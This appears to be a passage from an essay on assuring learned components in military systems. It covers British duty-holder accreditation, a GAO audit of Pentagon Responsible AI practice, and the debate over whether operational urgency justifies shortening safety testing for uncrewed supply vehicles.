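Britain built its present duty-holder system after the Nimrod review of 2009. The system works best when equipment and people are separate. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, describe how the Royal Navy uses it. Equipment authorities argue that a machine is safe to operate, and training authorities make sure sailors can operate it safely. A commanding officer puts the two together, accepts minor risks and passes major ones to more senior duty holders. The paper compares this to British motoring, where a car has a test certificate and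 its driver has a licence.

A learned component is equipment, but it makes decisions that a trained person used to make. Spayne, a serving naval weapon engineer, and colleagues at Cranfield University argue that equipment authorities cannot assess it with the usual software integrity levels. Training authorities know how to examine sailors but have no data scientists to examine training data. The duty holder may therefore receive assurances from both authorities, neither of which covers the detector's judgement.

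The researchers interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry. Most confused automated systems, which follow rules that engineers wrote, with autonomous ones, although they knew equipment such as the Phalanx gun in detail. This suggests that duty holders may misjudge risk, but it falls well short of showing it, because the researchers didn't give participants a safety case and ask for a decision.

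Spayne and colleagues propose a third category of approval, for systems that are "safe to operate itself safely". A system would start with interim accreditation for a particular environment and earn full accreditation through consistent safe performance in use. The navy could withdraw either accreditation at any time. This resembles the staged release described above and gives a duty holder an option between full approval and refusal.

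The paper also proposes sending data from operations back to the people who curate the training data, so that they can reissue the system in a form better suited to its environment. But every reissue interrupts the record that full accreditation depends on, and the paper does not resolve this problem. A detector reissued every month would stay on interim accreditation for ever, unless the navy adopted rules for how much of the old version's record may count towards the new one's.

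The paper's other recommendation, which is easier to apply, is that a project team answer a series of go/no-go questions before buying, including whether the system needs to be autonomous, given what assurance will cost. Spayne and colleagues think it is not viable today to buy systems meant to operate autonomously by default, and would keep autonomy for exceptional states, such as when an operator is incapacitated. They describe their conclusions as preliminary, and were still testing their model in interviews when they wrote. The supply vehicles are a fair challenge to their view, because they are being bought specifically to take drivers off a dangerous road.

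A duty holder doesn't have to understand the network. Few could check the metallurgy of a winch, but they sign for winches because they can rely on people who can. For a learned component, they need the claim in terms they can weigh, such as one collision every two months and no use in fog. They also need an independent specialist who has looked at the data and will say what is wrong with it. The shortage of such specialists is probably a bigger obstacle than duty holders' own lack of knowledge.

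### What the auditors found at the Pentagon

The United States has a similar shortage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out Responsible AI, its policy for making AI safe and trustworthy. The policy is based on six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work. The Pentagon has told projects to follow the tenets, but they are not binding the way a department instruction is.

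GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all its armed services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered for one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition. They responded between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, so the survey covers less than 3 per cent of them, and GAO cautions against generalising from it.

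| Finding | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The office had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

These figures come from NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The first is the least alarming, since teams are supposed to find risks. The four offices that had identified no risks may deserve more attention. The third figure matters most for fast fielding, because limits on use and staged releases work only if somebody monitors the system. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

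Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data, algorithms or characteristics, and that a Marine Corps respondent could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks. A supplier in either position would struggle to complete the data and learning stages of an AMLAS safety case, however much time it had.

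The division that runs the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) adds that 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete in April and that the council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that working together would have eased problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October.

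The audit shows that the department raised its speed targets when few people could have checked the evidence, and their number was shrinking after the earlier cut to the test office. It does not identify an unsafe weapon.

### Does urgency justify a lower threshold?

Hegseth has argued for speed in general terms. In a January 2026 speech that NPR quotes, he called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". British policy allows a more specific argument, because the Ministry of Defence lets officials consider a safety measure's effect on operations, as well as its cost, when they decide whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

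The specific version is strong. In the rationale above, one driver a month dies in crewed trucks. The uncrewed fleet has about 4,800 encounters in that time. If one collision in ten is fatal, as assumed earlier, the fleet would have to hit ten people a month, a miss rate of 1 in 480, to cause as many deaths as using crewed trucks does. If crewed trucks stayed in use for the 187 days needed to prove a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, about six drivers would die.

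But the same calculation also gives the amount of evidence needed before fielding. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 480 takes about 1,440 encounters without a miss. The fleet would meet that many people in nine days, and staging the encounters would take 48 vehicle hours. Urgency therefore supports shortening the test but not skipping it, because a fleet that missed 1 person in 100 would kill nearly five people a month to save one driver.

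Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, has made the best-known argument on the other side. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West trace today's risk thresholds for defence and other safety-critical systems to Cold War nuclear risk analyses. No such thresholds exist for AI. As a result, they argue, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have promoted looser ones by appealing to an arms race and speculative dangers, and have replaced established safety methods with vaguer terms. Khlaaf and Myers West want general-purpose models to meet the same assurance standards as any other military system, and the public to have a say in how much harm is acceptable.

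The recent history of the 30-day rule gives their complaint some support. A board can waive tests without anyone first stating what risk the tests were meant to reduce. GAO also reports that the January strategy directed the department to understand Responsible AI as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. That directive concerns what a supplier may forbid and has little to do with whether a model works.

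Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago, but that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now buys. They report that the military used the AI model Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Whether a safety case could support the claim that a human checked each target would depend on how many people shared the work and what other information they could see. The Pentagon later expanded its list of approved AI vendors for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which suggests that fewer tests do not guarantee faster results.

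Some of this dispute is about facts that people could establish, such as how many drivers die each month on the present route, and whether a month's delay comes from testing or from waiting for money, parts and a decision. Kane and Chaudhry also predict that soldiers will bypass a model whose failures nobody has mapped, in which case skipping the evaluation would save no time. The army could check this by counting how often soldiers switch a system off. Claims about an arms race are much harder to test and should carry less weight in the safety case for a particular truck.

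The remaining disagreement is about whose risk is acceptable, which better data would not settle. The drivers are soldiers, but some of the people on the tracks are villagers who never agreed to the risk. Many people would refuse to trade six drivers' deaths for three villagers' deaths, even though fewer people would die. British policy allows for that refusal, since a risk can be ALARP and still be intolerable to society. Hegseth would not let an unknown danger hold up a weapon until someone had shown that the danger existed, while Khlaaf and West would keep the system out of use until its makers had shown that it met a threshold. An accountable person who signs for the supply vehicles after nine days has taken a position between them, and should record the miss rate they accepted, the deaths they expected to prevent, and who would be harmed if they were wrong.
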